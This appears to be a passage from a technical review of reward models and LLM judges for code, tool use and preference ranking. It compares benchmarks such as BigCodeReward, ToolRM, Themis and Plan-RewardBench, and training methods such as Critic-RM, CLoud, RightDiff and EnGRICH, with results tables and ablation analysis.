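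The inventory comes from a conversation in *One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025), the ToolRM paper. The assistant also passed the list to a tool called count_items, which returned 3 because the list has three entries. A response that reported three red items would match the latest tool output and still be wrong. To reject it, a reward model has to distinguish the number of entries, which the tool counted, from the quantities the user wanted. All the evidence is in the conversation, so a mistake here would come from a lack of skill.

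Many tests leave out part of this evidence. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Agents via Planning* that RewardBench shows only the final response, and that an earlier test of function calls covers only their names and arguments. Neither can test whether a reward model catches a fluent answer that contradicts what the tool returned.

### Code with and without execution results

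Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BigCodeArena*, directly measured the effect of execution results. On their website, users gave a programming request to two anonymous language models, and the site ran both programs and displayed the results at the same time. Users could try the programs and edit the code before voting. Zhuo and colleagues removed conversations with fewer than two turns or no executed code, then turned the remaining 4,731 votes into a test called BigCodeReward.

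Fifteen LLM judges took the test twice, first with the code alone and then with the execution results, which could include text logs and screenshots. The judges could choose either response or a tie, so random guessing would score about 33%.

Thirteen of the judges did better overall with the results, by an average of 5.3 points, while the two InternVL3 models did worse. The table shows accuracy in per cent without and with the results.

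| Topic | Average change for the other 13 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | InternVL3-78B | InternVL3-38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram creation | +13.7 | 56.4 → 76.5 | 49.7 → 39.2 | 52.3 → 37.8 |
| Scientific computing | +6.9 | 57.4 → 63.7 | 54.8 → 46.6 | 51.7 → 50.8 |
| Problem solving | +6.8 | 52.2 → 63.1 | 50.7 → 54.5 | 52.9 → 57.8 |
| Game development | +5.4 | 58.8 → 68.8 | 60.0 → 47.0 | 59.2 → 46.0 |
| Web design | +3.4 | 61.6 → 65.8 | 60.0 → 42.9 | 56.5 → 43.3 |
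| Creative coding | +2.9 | 67.1 → 71.6 | 65.5 → 45.0 | 63.4 → 44.3 |
| All votes | +5.3 | 58.7 → 66.2 | 57.3 → 46.8 | 55.9 → 48.0 |

Diagrams gained by far the most, probably because it is hard to picture a diagram from the code that draws it. Going by the percentages, there were only about 150 diagram votes, but all 13 judges improved on diagrams. Zhuo and colleagues write that the gains were smaller in problem solving, although their figures show a larger average gain there than in game development.

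The InternVL3 models improved only on problem solving, where the output is more likely to be text. They lost the most in creative coding, where the output is usually visual. Apparently, the screenshots confused them because they lacked the skill to use the extra evidence. Some stronger judges also did not benefit from seeing results on particular topics. In creative coding, for example, GPT-4.1 lost 0.5 points, Gemma-3-27B lost 2.1 and GLM-4.5V lost 2.4.

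*PIPer* (2025) also found that giving an LLM judge more evidence didn't noticeably improve the policy trained with its predictions as rewards. The judge predicted whether shell scripts would set up a software project correctly. *PIPer* tried giving it information about the project's files, and separately replacing it with an agent that could explore the files with tools. Only the policy was measured, so the judge may have become more accurate without making the policy noticeably better.

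Even with execution results, the best judge on BigCodeReward agreed with only 66.2% of the human votes. The judges still lacked some of the voters' evidence, because voters could play a game while the judges saw only its opening screen. Much of the disagreement may also be a matter of taste. Each vote came from the one user who had the conversation, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed, or how much higher a judge's accuracy could go.

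### How ToolRM learns to judge tool calls

ToolRM is a family of generative reward models that compare two responses containing tool calls. Li and colleagues built its training pairs from seven public datasets of tool-use conversations. They split each conversation at every assistant message, treating that message as the response and everything before it as the history. They kept the response as a reference answer if its calls matched the tools' specifications and the next message contained no failed tool result. Five language models then wrote new responses to the same history.

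A set of rules scores each new response against the reference. The score is 0 if the number of calls differs or if the response repeats a call. Otherwise, the rules compare each reference call $c_i^*$ with the response's calls to the same tool and take the closest match:

$$s_i = \max_{\hat{c}} \frac{\text{arguments with the same value in } c_i^* \text{ and } \hat{c}}{\text{distinct arguments in } c_i^* \text{ or } \hat{c}}, \qquad \hat{s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

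If the response never calls the right tool, $s_i$ is 0. $N$ is the number of calls in the reference.

Suppose the reference contains two calls, one to look up red items and one to look up blue items, both for 5 October. A response that gets the red call right but looks up blue items for 4 October scores 1 on the first call and 1/2 on the second, for an average of 0.75. The rules are easy to run and consistent, but strict. A response that reaches the same goal with one call instead of two scores 0, and "NYC" doesn't match "New York".

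Li and colleagues then removed histories where all the sampled responses scored 1, because there was nothing to compare, and those where none did, because the reference was probably faulty. From the remaining histories they paired responses with different scores and grouped the pairs by source dataset and by score gap, in steps of 0.1. They drew 30,000 pairs from these groups as evenly as possible, so the final set includes both near-ties and obvious differences. Within each group they took the most complex pairs first, measuring complexity by the number of calls and arguments in the reference.

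The reward model reads the history and both responses, writes an evaluation of each and names the better one. Nobody supplies model critiques for it to copy. It makes eight attempts at each pair and earns 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the text of each attempt more or less likely according to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$. If six of the eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Critiques that tend to lead to correct choices become more common. An earlier version that graded one response at a time learned to imitate the distribution of scores in the training set instead of analysing the calls.

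The main test is the set of 2,983 pairs that Li and colleagues built from tasks kept out of training. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Scorer | All pairs | Pairs from multi-turn tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before training | 57.6 | 33.5 |
| The same model after ToolRM training | 71.9 | 52.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.2 | 41.0 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward (scalar) | 71.2 | 61.2 |

InternLM2, a scalar model, had an easier test than ToolRM, a generative one. A generative model had to choose correctly with the responses in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%, while a scalar model had to rank each pair correctly only once and would score 50% by guessing. ToolRM's lead over InternLM2 on all pairs therefore understates the difference, and its deficit on multi-turn pairs may not be real. Some of ToolRM's own gain of 14.3 points may also come from giving the same verdict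 in both orders more often, which training encouraged by swapping the order in half of the examples.

Missing evidence may also lower scores on the multi-turn pairs. The underlying benchmark tests correctness by checking the state that the calls leave behind, but the responses being compared contain only that turn's calls, joined together, so a judge has to work out what each call would have done.

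With 30,000 pairs, balanced selection gave 71.9% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for random selection. Accuracy fell when the set grew to 40,000 pairs, because the added pairs were simpler.

Li and colleagues also used ToolRM on ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark. When a 4-billion-parameter policy revised its calls after reading ToolRM's critiques, its accuracy rose by 11.4 points. Critiques from the untrained version of the same judge raised accuracy by 2.0 points less, but averaged 3,211 tokens against ToolRM's 1,111. In best-of-16 sampling, ToolRM's choices were 1.3 points more accurate than the untrained judge's. Both benchmarks involve tool use, so the results don't show whether the training helped or harmed ToolRM's judgement of chat, mathematics or ordinary code.

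### Themis: judging code on more than correctness

A program can pass every test and still be slow or insecure. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) built a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs of responses that covers five qualities (correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security) in eight programming languages. Many pairs come from changes programmers made to public code on GitHub, with the improved version as the chosen response. Language models checked the purpose of each change and wrote a matching request. Other pairs come from existing datasets, some with speed or correctness measured by running the code.

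Paul and colleagues also trained scalar reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, first on 110,000 general preference pairs and then on more than 350,000 code pairs. Most code examples included an instruction naming one quality to judge. The reward models never run the code. The 32B version averages 91.8% on the test, compared with 81.2% for the best existing model, Athene-RM-70B.

Paul and colleagues trained versions of the 8B model, each on pairs about a single quality, to see how the qualities affect one another. The table compares the accuracy of these versions with that of the full version and two existing models of the same size.

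| Model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis, all five qualities | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |
| Correctness pairs only | 90.3 | 58.8 | 70.1 | 62.3 | 75.6 |
| Speed pairs only | 74.9 | 82.7 | 66.5 | 60.2 | 69.3 |
| Memory pairs only | 70.0 | 67.8 | 83.7 | 56.3 | 68.7 |
| Readability pairs only | 76.6 | 60.2 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 67.7 |
| Security pairs only | 78.7 | 60.1 | 73.1 | 58.8 | 87.3 |
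| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87.3 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 |

Every version saw the same code at test time. The version trained only on correctness ranked 58.8% of the speed pairs correctly, while the version trained only on speed ranked 82.7% correctly. The code therefore contained enough evidence to judge most of the pairs without running it, but the first version hadn't been trained to use that evidence. CodeScaler, the Skywork model further trained on unit-test results, is no better than Skywork here, even on correctness.

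Training on all five qualities gave the best accuracy on each of them. Paul and colleagues see this as positive transfer between qualities, but the full training set is also larger than any of its parts. A fair comparison would hold the number of pairs fixed.

Paul and colleagues did hold the number of training pairs fixed when comparing languages, at 50,000 per run. A version trained only on Python scored 86.0% on Python, 83.4% on JavaScript and 69.8% on C++. A version trained only on Java did better on C++, at 79.6%. They conclude that training on Python transfers better to languages that also check data types while the program runs, and training on Java to languages that fix types in advance. They also say that accuracy differs only slightly between languages for all their versions, but the Python-only version's accuracy varies by more than 16 points.

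The Themis models probably have an advantage on this test because the same procedure collected GitHub changes for both training and testing, although from separate projects and different years. Code that someone has just improved may have recognisable features, such as an extra input check, that a reward model can learn to favour without detecting the original flaw. On a separate test of correct and incorrect programs altered to fool judges, the 8B Themis model scored 72 to 75% depending on the language, about the same as CodeScaler, and the 32B version scored 81 to 83%.

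Some generative models did worse than guessing on the Themis test. LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, which led the factuality domain of RewardBench 2, scored 27.9%. Paul and colleagues blame the scores that such models write out as text, which are often too coarse to separate two similar programs.

### Long tasks with many tool calls

An agent that plans a trip or repairs software may make dozens of tool calls. Its trajectory is the full record of messages, calls and results. Plan-RewardBench, an April 2026 benchmark from Wang and colleagues, contains 1,171 pairs of trajectories. Most come from agents attempting the same task, and the rest contain errors added on purpose, such as a budget mistake or an outdated plan. Three language models graded each trajectory, and a further check confirmed which one in each pair was better.

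The tasks mix reasoning with tool use, but the benchmark has no separate category for coding. Every scorer receives the tool descriptions, calls and results. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two scalar models, one generative reward model (RRM-32B) and two LLM judges.

| Task type | Pairs | Inf-ORM-70B | Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | RRM-32B | Qwen-Plus | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, one user request, easy | 144 | 79.9 | 64.9 | 75.2 | 84.6 | 83.9 |
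| Planning, one user request, hard | 158 | 74.1 | 70.6 | 70.8 | 74.7 | 62.2 |
| Planning, several requests, easy | 109 | 70.3 | 70.6 | 68.5 | 68.4 | 64.0 |
| Planning, several requests, hard | 73 | 65.0 | 61.4 | 62.1 | 68.8 | 45.8 |
| Recovery from tool errors | 361 | 69.8 | 75.4 | 67.2 | 73.8 | 69.4 |
| Irrelevant or unavailable tools | 275 | 66.9 | 65.5 | 61.2 | 63.7 | 69.7 |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 51 | 58.5 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 55.9 | 84.8 |
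| Average of the seven | | 69.2 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 68.5 |

Qwen-Plus has the highest average of the about 21 scorers tested, but GPT-5 is far better at judging refusals, though no better than chance on the hardest planning pairs. The small Skywork model is the best at judging error recovery. A scalar model may do well there because error messages are explicit.

Since the results are in the input, missing evidence is unlikely to explain most of the errors. Wang and colleagues describe several failures of skill. When a user changes a request midway, weak judges often reward the agent for completing the original one. They also favour unnecessary tool calls over a direct answer, and give credit for retrying a failed call even when the agent repeats it exactly.

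Wrong labels don't seem to explain the low planning scores either. Two people who compared 80 planning pairs agreed with a kappa of 0.71, which means they agreed on about 86% of pairs if each trajectory was equally likely to win. If their mistakes were independent and equally common, each was right about 92% of the time. A perfect judge would score about 92% against labels of that quality, well above the 68.8% that Qwen-Plus reached on the hardest pairs. But the audit didn't separate easy from hard planning pairs, and the labels on the hard ones may be less reliable.

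Accuracy also fell with length. Wang and colleagues report that it collapsed above 32,000 tokens, with several scorers below 50%, but this result is probably based on very few pairs. Even in the split with the longest inputs, the two trajectories in a pair average about 13,000 tokens combined, and no single input in the benchmark exceeds 30,000.

*ToolPRMBench* (2026) tests process reward models on tool-using agents. It finds that larger and generally more capable models do better but still need specialised training. This also suggests that skill is a common limit.

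In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for software repair to predict from an agent's trajectory whether its changes would pass a set of tests, without seeing the results of those tests. It scored a random successful attempt above a random failed one 80.5% of the time on trajectories from one policy, and 75.5% of the time on those from a stronger policy. These figures include comparisons between different tasks, so a model can raise them just by recognising which tasks are easy. Shum and colleagues also warn that the tests can be too specific or even unrelated to the problem, so running code can also produce misleading evidence.

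### Separating missing evidence from missing skill

BigCodeReward varies the evidence while keeping the judge and the pairs the same. If accuracy rises, the judge had been missing evidence it could use. If accuracy doesn't rise, the new evidence may be irrelevant, or the judge may be unable to read it. Replacing a screenshot with a sentence such as "the second program shows a blank page" would help distinguish these two explanations. If the sentence improves accuracy and the screenshot doesn't, the judge has trouble reading images. Giving the judge results from an unrelated program would test whether any gain comes from the content of the results.

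The Themis and ToolRM experiments change the training but keep the input the same. A gain therefore shows that the original model was not fully using the evidence in that input, although the new model may have learned a shortcut instead of the intended skill.

A study that adds new evidence and training separately, but never together, would miss the gain from a judge learning to use that evidence. Suppose a judge scores 60% on prompts that combine coding and tool use. Adding execution results raises its accuracy to 65%, training it without them raises it to 66%, and training it with them raises it to 80%. The separate gains add up to only 11 points, so the other 9 points of the 20-point gain come from learning to use the results.

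*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains judges to write and run code while they compare responses. Its 8-billion-parameter judge beat 32-billion-parameter reward models on a set of human preferences and correctness labels, and reached 96% of Claude Opus 4's score on RewardBench 2. But those comparisons involve different models, so they don't show how much of the result came from running code and how much from the training. You et al. compared five judges that gather evidence or check their work in several steps, and found uneven gains on three benchmarks. They point out that these benchmarks mostly test preferences, so they give a judge little chance to show that it is good at finding missing evidence.

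No published study appears to have varied both the evidence a judge sees and the training it receives on combined tasks, such as CrossEval's tool use and coding. Such a study would need to test one judge on the same response pairs under four conditions, with and without the tool results and with and without relevant training. The pairs should also include single-skill tasks, because a judge that can't read a program's output will fail on coding alone as well as on the combination.

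## Training methods meant to widen generalisation

To show that a training method widens generalisation, researchers need to apply it and the ordinary method to the same base model and preference pairs, then test both resulting models on subtasks that the pairs leave out. Most papers on new methods include at least one comparison with the same model and pairs. Very few include a held-out subtask, because developers usually train on as many domains as they can.

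### How Critic-RM learns to write critiques

A scalar reward model computes its score in a single pass through the network. Critic-RM writes a critique first, which lets it use the language model's ability to analyse text. Preference datasets rarely include critiques, so Yu and colleagues generate them with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the same model they then train.

The model writes ten critiques of each response, each with a score from 1 to 10. Yu and colleagues average the ten scores and keep a preference pair only if the chosen response has the higher average. This filter removes some mislabelled pairs, but also correctly labelled pairs that the model misjudges, which may be the ones it most needs to learn from.

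Some critiques in the remaining pairs are still poor. One variant, Critic-RM-Summ, has the model combine the ten critiques into summaries, shuffling their order to vary the results. The other, Critic-RM-Rank, has the model grade each critique from 1 to 10 and keeps the best two.

The finished reward model has two output layers on one network. One writes a critique $z$, and the other computes a score from the prompt, the response and the critique. The scoring loss is the usual pairwise loss with the critiques added to the input, and the critique loss makes the saved critiques more probable:

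$$\ell_r = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,[y_c;z_c]) - r(x,[y_r;z_r])\big), \qquad \ell_c = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{z\in Z_c}\log q(z\mid x,y_c) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{z\in Z_r}\log q(z\mid x,y_r)$$

$Z_c$ and $Z_r$ are the saved critiques of the chosen and rejected responses, $K$ is the number saved for each, and $q$ is the probability that the model gives to a critique. The combined loss changes during training:

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \lambda(t)\,\ell_c + \big(1-\lambda(t)\big)\,\ell_r, \qquad \lambda(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{in the first epoch} \\ 1 - 0.9\,\dfrac{t-T}{T} & \text{in the second epoch}\end{cases}$$

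In the first epoch, or pass through the training data, the model learns only to write critiques. In the second, the weight on critiques falls steadily from 1 to 0.1 while the weight on preferences rises from 0 to 0.9. Critiques come first because critique writing improves with repeated training, whereas reward models often overfit after more than one epoch.

Yu and colleagues derive the two losses by treating the critique as a hidden step between the response and the preference. The derived critique loss penalises the model for writing anything a perfect critic would not. They replace it with $\ell_c$ because the original could make the model's critiques less varied. The derivation therefore supports training on both critiques and preferences, but it doesn't show that this combination of losses is the best.

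### What the ablations show

The ablations each remove or change one part of the method and use average accuracy on RewardBench as the measure. Keeping $\lambda$ constant lowered accuracy, and so did training on preferences before critiques. Two epochs were better than one, but a third added little. Both ways of refining critiques helped. Without the filter on pairs, accuracy was poor, especially in the harder chat domain.

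The filter also improved the standard reward model, so some of the method's benefit may come from cleaner preference pairs rather than from critiques. Yu and colleagues trained the standard model on the same pairs as Critic-RM, but they don't make clear whether those pairs were filtered.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent by RewardBench domain. SynRM and CLoud, which also use critiques, were reimplemented using the same pairs and base model.

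| Scorer | Chat | Harder chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B judge, no reward training | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Standard | 98.3 | 74.5 | 88.0 | 83.8 |
| SynRM | 97.6 | 76.8 | 88.5 | 86.3 |
| CLoud | 98.0 | 75.6 | 87.6 | 89.0 |
| Critic-RM-Summ | 98.0 | 77.0 | 88.9 | 94.5 |
| Critic-RM-Rank | 97.5 | 79.6 | 90.6 | 94.1 |

More than half of Critic-RM's overall gain comes from safety, a familiar domain because the training pairs include two sources of safety data. The prompt for safety critiques also contains rules that closely match what the benchmark rewards, such as not refusing a harmless request. A standard reward model has to learn those rules from the pairs.

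The gains are smaller on preference data from new sources. Besides the 4.6-point gain for Critic-RM-Rank on CrossEval, Yu and colleagues report gains of 1.1 points for Rank and 2.8 points for Summ on the Reddit pairs, and about 2 points for both on QA Feedback. With 3,000 Reddit pairs and about 2,000 from QA Feedback, only the 2.8-point gain is clearly larger than sampling error.

CriticBench, which tests whether models can judge the correctness of other models' solutions, gives better evidence of a new skill. On its algorithmic tasks, which none of the training sources specifically targets, Critic-RM-Rank scored 86.1 on the F1 measure of accuracy, compared with 60.4 for the untrained 70B judge and 57.2 for CLoud. On code, it scored only 4 points higher than the judge. However, writing a correct critique differs somewhat from ranking two responses, and the CriticBench comparison excludes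 the standard model because it can't write critiques.

### Fewer pairs, and more computation

Critiques help most when training pairs are scarce. This table shows average RewardBench accuracy with different shares of the training data.

| Share of pairs | Standard | SynRM | CLoud | Critic-RM-Summ | Critic-RM-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.5 | 86.3 | 85.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |
| 30% | 83.6 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
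| 50% | 85.9 | 87.3 | 87.4 | 89.5 | 89.8 |
| 100% | 86.4 | 87.3 | 87.6 | 89.6 | 90.5 |

Trained on a tenth of the pairs, the standard model is less accurate than the untrained 70B judge, which averages 84.0%. It needs many pairs to recover the ability the language model already had when it could generate text. The critique-writing models keep more of that ability from the start. This gives some reason to expect critiques to help on held-out subtasks, which have no training pairs, but the 10% sample presumably still covered every domain in the full set.

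Critic-RM scores responses more slowly than a standard reward model. A standard model reads a response once, while Critic-RM must also generate a critique token by token. Averaging the scores from 32 critiques raised Critic-RM-Rank's accuracy from 90.5% to 91.0% and Critic-RM-Summ's from 89.6% to 90.5%, with most of the gain in reasoning and safety. At 32 critiques per response, best-of-16 sampling would need 512 critiques for every prompt. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the extra time but give no measurements of it.

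The Critic-RM paper lists testing only one base model as a limitation. The method relies on that model to write its own training critiques and decide which pairs to keep. A weaker model might discard many good pairs and learn from bad critiques, so results from a capable 70B model don't show that an 8B one would benefit.

### CLoud and critiques from a stronger model

If a reward model writes poor critiques, a stronger model can write them instead. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) give the reward model a critique of each response, written by another language model. Their method, SynRM, doesn't train the reward model to write critiques, so it needs the other model whenever it scores a response. They found that high-quality critiques improved accuracy and data efficiency.

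CLoud needs the stronger model only during training. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) started from Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B Instruct labelled the preference pairs and wrote a critique of each response. The smaller models first learned to imitate these critiques. Each then wrote its own critiques of the same responses, which were used to train its reward layer. The loss for this second step combined preference and critique terms, as in Critic-RM, but with a fixed weight.

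CLoud beat ordinary reward models built from the same base models and trained on the same preference pairs by 4.65 points on RewardBench at 8B and 5.84 at 70B. It scored higher in every domain, including safety, which Ankner and colleagues don't list among the topics of their training prompts. Both kinds of model were trained on a teacher model's labels, but only CLoud also learned from the teacher's explanations, so its advantage reflects that extra training as well as the practice of writing before scoring.

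The reward layer has to train on the model's own critiques. When Ankner and colleagues trained it on the teacher's critiques instead, average accuracy fell by 5.60 points at 8B and 3.03 at 70B. The drop at 8B exceeds the whole gain over the ordinary reward model. The reward layer had presumably learned to rely on better critiques than it received at test time. This is a failure to generalise to different critiques rather than to a different task.

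Averaging scores over extra critiques helped CLoud only in reasoning, by at most 0.70 points. Within reasoning, the 8B model gained consistently only on responses of one or two sentences, and it did worse on longer responses when it used more than eight critiques. Averaging can't correct the score if the model misses the same error every time.

When Yu and colleagues reimplemented CLoud, it beat the standard model by only 1.2 points. Their base model had already learned to follow instructions, and their standard model was much stronger than the one CLoud originally beat. SynRM, which reads critiques without learning to write them, was only 0.3 points behind CLoud, so on these pairs learning to write critiques added little accuracy beyond what reading them provided.

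### DeepSeek-GRM and GRAM-R2

DeepSeek-GRM, from *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), first reads the prompt and the responses and writes principles for judging the responses. For a bedtime story, these might be a calm ending and suitability for a small child. For a sorting function, they might be speed and correct handling of an empty list. The model then uses the principles to critique and score each response.

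Its training has two stages. The developers first sample judgements from the model and fine-tune it on those that agree with the label, leaving out cases that are too easy. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for scoring the best response highest. At test time, they can sample several sets of principles for the same responses and add up the scores, since one set may cover a flaw that another does not. A second model can discard poor samples before the scores are added.

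The paper reports that DeepSeek-GRM does better across several benchmarks than scalar, pairwise and CLoud models retrained on the same base model, Gemma 2 27B, but that some tasks remain difficult. DeepSeek-GRM writes principles for each prompt, which should in theory help on unfamiliar tasks because nobody has to prepare a rubric. But the benchmarks cover broad, familiar domains, so they don't test this directly.

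GRAM-R2 is meant to reduce the need for labelled pairs by also training on unlabelled pairs, with verdicts and reasoning generated by a model. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 3-billion-parameter version scored 76.4% on HelpSteer3 but 50.9% on RewardBench 2. Its average over seven benchmarks was 63.8%, less than a point above an untrained Qwen3-4B. An earlier 4-billion-parameter model from the GRAM series scored higher on RewardBench 2 (66.0%) but slightly lower on HelpSteer3 (74.2%). The two models have different base models and training data, so the effect of self-training can't be isolated from these scores.

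### RightDiff: rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

A guess between two responses is right half the time, so reinforcement learning that rewards only the verdict will often reinforce a critique that reached the right verdict for a bad reason, such as length. To address this, *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also rewards the critique's reasons.

RightDiff compares two responses in four stages: it lists their differences and marks each as material or immaterial, turns the material ones into criteria, assesses both responses on every criterion, and picks a winner. Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, wrote the example judgements used for training. For the criteria stage, it was given only the prompt and the list of differences, not the full responses, which made it harder to invent criteria that favoured a response it already preferred.

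In reinforcement learning, a second model compares the reward model's stated differences and criteria with $K$ items of evidence from the larger model's judgement. The reward is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct verdict}] \times \frac{1}{K}\sum_{(i,j)\in\text{matches}} s_{ij}$$

where $s_{ij}$, from 0 to 1, measures how well claim $i$ matches evidence item $j$. Each claim can match only one item, and claims beyond the first $K$ don't count. Suppose there are three items of evidence and the model makes six claims. If the first three match with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, a correct verdict earns 0.5 and a wrong one earns nothing. The limits stop the model from listing every possible difference or making one vague claim that fits everything.

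The ablation compared several reward formulas on the same Qwen3-8B base model. The last column gives the share of verdicts that were correct without matching evidence.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right for unsupported reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example judgements only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 |
| Then rewarding only the verdict | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 |
| Then adding verdict and evidence rewards | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2 |
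| Then multiplying them (RightDiff) | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 |

Rewarding only the verdict raised accuracy on RewardBench by 1.2 points but lowered it by 1.7 on RM-Bench, which separates style from correctness. RightDiff raised accuracy on both benchmarks. Some of its gain may come from closer imitation of the larger model, since the evidence reward provides more of that model's judgement to copy.

The results vary more by domain than the averages suggest. All the models in this table use Qwen3-8B but have different training data. The first two columns are from RewardBench and the rest are from RM-Bench.

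| Model | Harder chat | Reasoning | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RightDiff | 82.6 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 75.9 | 63.2 | 92.4 |
| JudgeLRM | 60.5 | 93.7 | 54.2 | 86.4 | 65.5 | 91.3 |
| RubricARROW | 81.1 | 79.1 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 66.6 | 71.4 |
| FARE | 70.7 | 89.2 | 62.0 | 71.6 | 59.2 | 89.4 |

RightDiff scores far higher than JudgeLRM in chat but 10.5 points lower in mathematics. Listing differences may help most when two fluent answers differ in emphasis or in a small factual detail. In mathematics, judging the answers may depend mainly on solving the problem, which listing differences doesn't do.

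Chen and colleagues' claim that RightDiff surpasses all open-source reward models holds only for the models in their comparison. On RM-Bench, RightDiff averages 76.1%, below Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B at 81.4% and BR-RM-Qwen-8B at 85.0%. The training pairs also cover general chat, mathematics and code, so the results show improvement in familiar domains but not success in held-out ones.

### EnGRICH: criteria from human critiques

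EnGRICH also rewards good reasons, but its criteria are based on human-written critiques. Only 12,000 of its 60,000 training pairs have such a critique, all from HelpSteer3. The other 48,000 have just a preference label and cover general assistance, code, mathematics, safety, instruction following and writing.

Two helper models extend the human criteria to the rest. One writes a rubric of points that a good critique of the two responses should make. The other checks a critique against the rubric and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With $m$ matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect points, the critique's score is

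$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

A critique with three matched points, one missing and one incorrect scores $6/9 \approx 0.67$. If the incorrect point were missing instead, the critique would score 0.75, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does. The reward model receives 0 for a wrong verdict and $1 + \lambda q$ for a correct one, where $\lambda$ weights the critique quality $q$.

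If all of the model's attempts at a pair are wrong, they earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. EnGRICH then shows the model the rubric and the marks for one failed attempt, without revealing the preferred response, and lets it try again. A correct second attempt replaces the first.

The rubric writer keeps learning during this process. Its reward depends on whether its rubrics score critiques with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones. On the HelpSteer3 pairs, its rubrics must also agree with those drawn from human critiques. After training, the reward model works without either helper.

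Li and colleagues compared EnGRICH with reinforcement learning on the verdict alone, using the same 60,000 pairs and two base models. The last column gives EnGRICH's results when the rubric writer is frozen after its initial training on human critiques.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B, verdict only | Qwen3-4B, EnGRICH | Gemma 3 12B, verdict only | Gemma 3 12B, EnGRICH | Gemma 3 12B, rubric writer frozen |
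|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 75.2 | 77.1 | 75.8 | 77.7 | 77.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.3 | 65.4 | 55.6 | 59.9 | 54.0 |
| RM-Bench | 73.8 | 75.1 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 71.6 |
| SCAN-HPD | 74.6 | 77.5 | 75.2 | 78.3 | 75.9 |
| HREF (instruction following) | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.3 | 66.9 | 61.8 |
| LitBench (creative writing) | 63.3 | 65.7 | 66.7 | 69.6 | 66.1 |
| WQ-Arena (writing quality) | 56.1 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 65.2 | 60.5 |
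| Average | 65.9 | 69.2 | 67.4 | 70.3 | 66.7 |

EnGRICH improved scores on all seven benchmarks with both base models. Two of the benchmarks, HelpSteer3 and LitBench, also supplied training pairs. Qwen gained an average of 2.1 points on those two and 3.8 on the other five, while Gemma gained 2.4 and 3.1. The method therefore works on new datasets, but it is unclear whether it works on new capabilities, because the training pairs already cover most of the skills tested and Li and colleagues report only total scores for RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench.

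The frozen version helps to explain where the gain comes from. It was 1.2 points more accurate than verdict-only training on HelpSteer3, the source of the human critiques, but less accurate on five of the other six benchmarks. The criteria learned from HelpSteer3 made the model's judgements worse on most other benchmarks until the rubric writer adapted to the other data.

EnGRICH used another language model, Qwen3.7-Max, to turn the human critiques into rubrics and to mark example critiques for training the checker. Verdict-only training did not have this extra supervision, so the comparison holds the pairs and the base models fixed, but not the total amount of supervision.

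### Training on pairs and attribute scores together

Instead of written critiques, developers can use numerical ratings of separate attributes, such as the correctness and verbosity scores in HelpSteer2. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains one network on both kinds of data. The network turns a prompt and response into a vector $h(x,y)$. One output layer computes an overall score $w \cdot h$, and another computes a list of attribute scores $Vh$. In simplified form, the loss is

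$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(w\cdot h(x,y_c) - w\cdot h(x,y_r)\big) + \lambda\,\big\lVert V h(x',y') - a\big\rVert^2$$

The first term uses a preference pair. The second uses a response $y'$ with human attribute ratings $a$, which can come from a different dataset.

The argument is that each kind of data makes up for a weakness in the other. Preference labels can leave correctness and length confounded, but a model has to represent the two separately to predict a correctness rating of 4 and a verbosity rating of 1 for the same response. Attribute ratings are expensive and fairly scarce, but preference pairs give the shared network many more examples of what makes a response better.

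The paper reports that attribute training made the overall score harder to exploit under distribution shift. It also reports that pairwise training improved the attribute scores enough for a 7B model to beat a 70B baseline. The first result is more directly relevant to generalisation. The models compared in the second differ in size and origin, so the training method may not be the only reason the 7B model did better.

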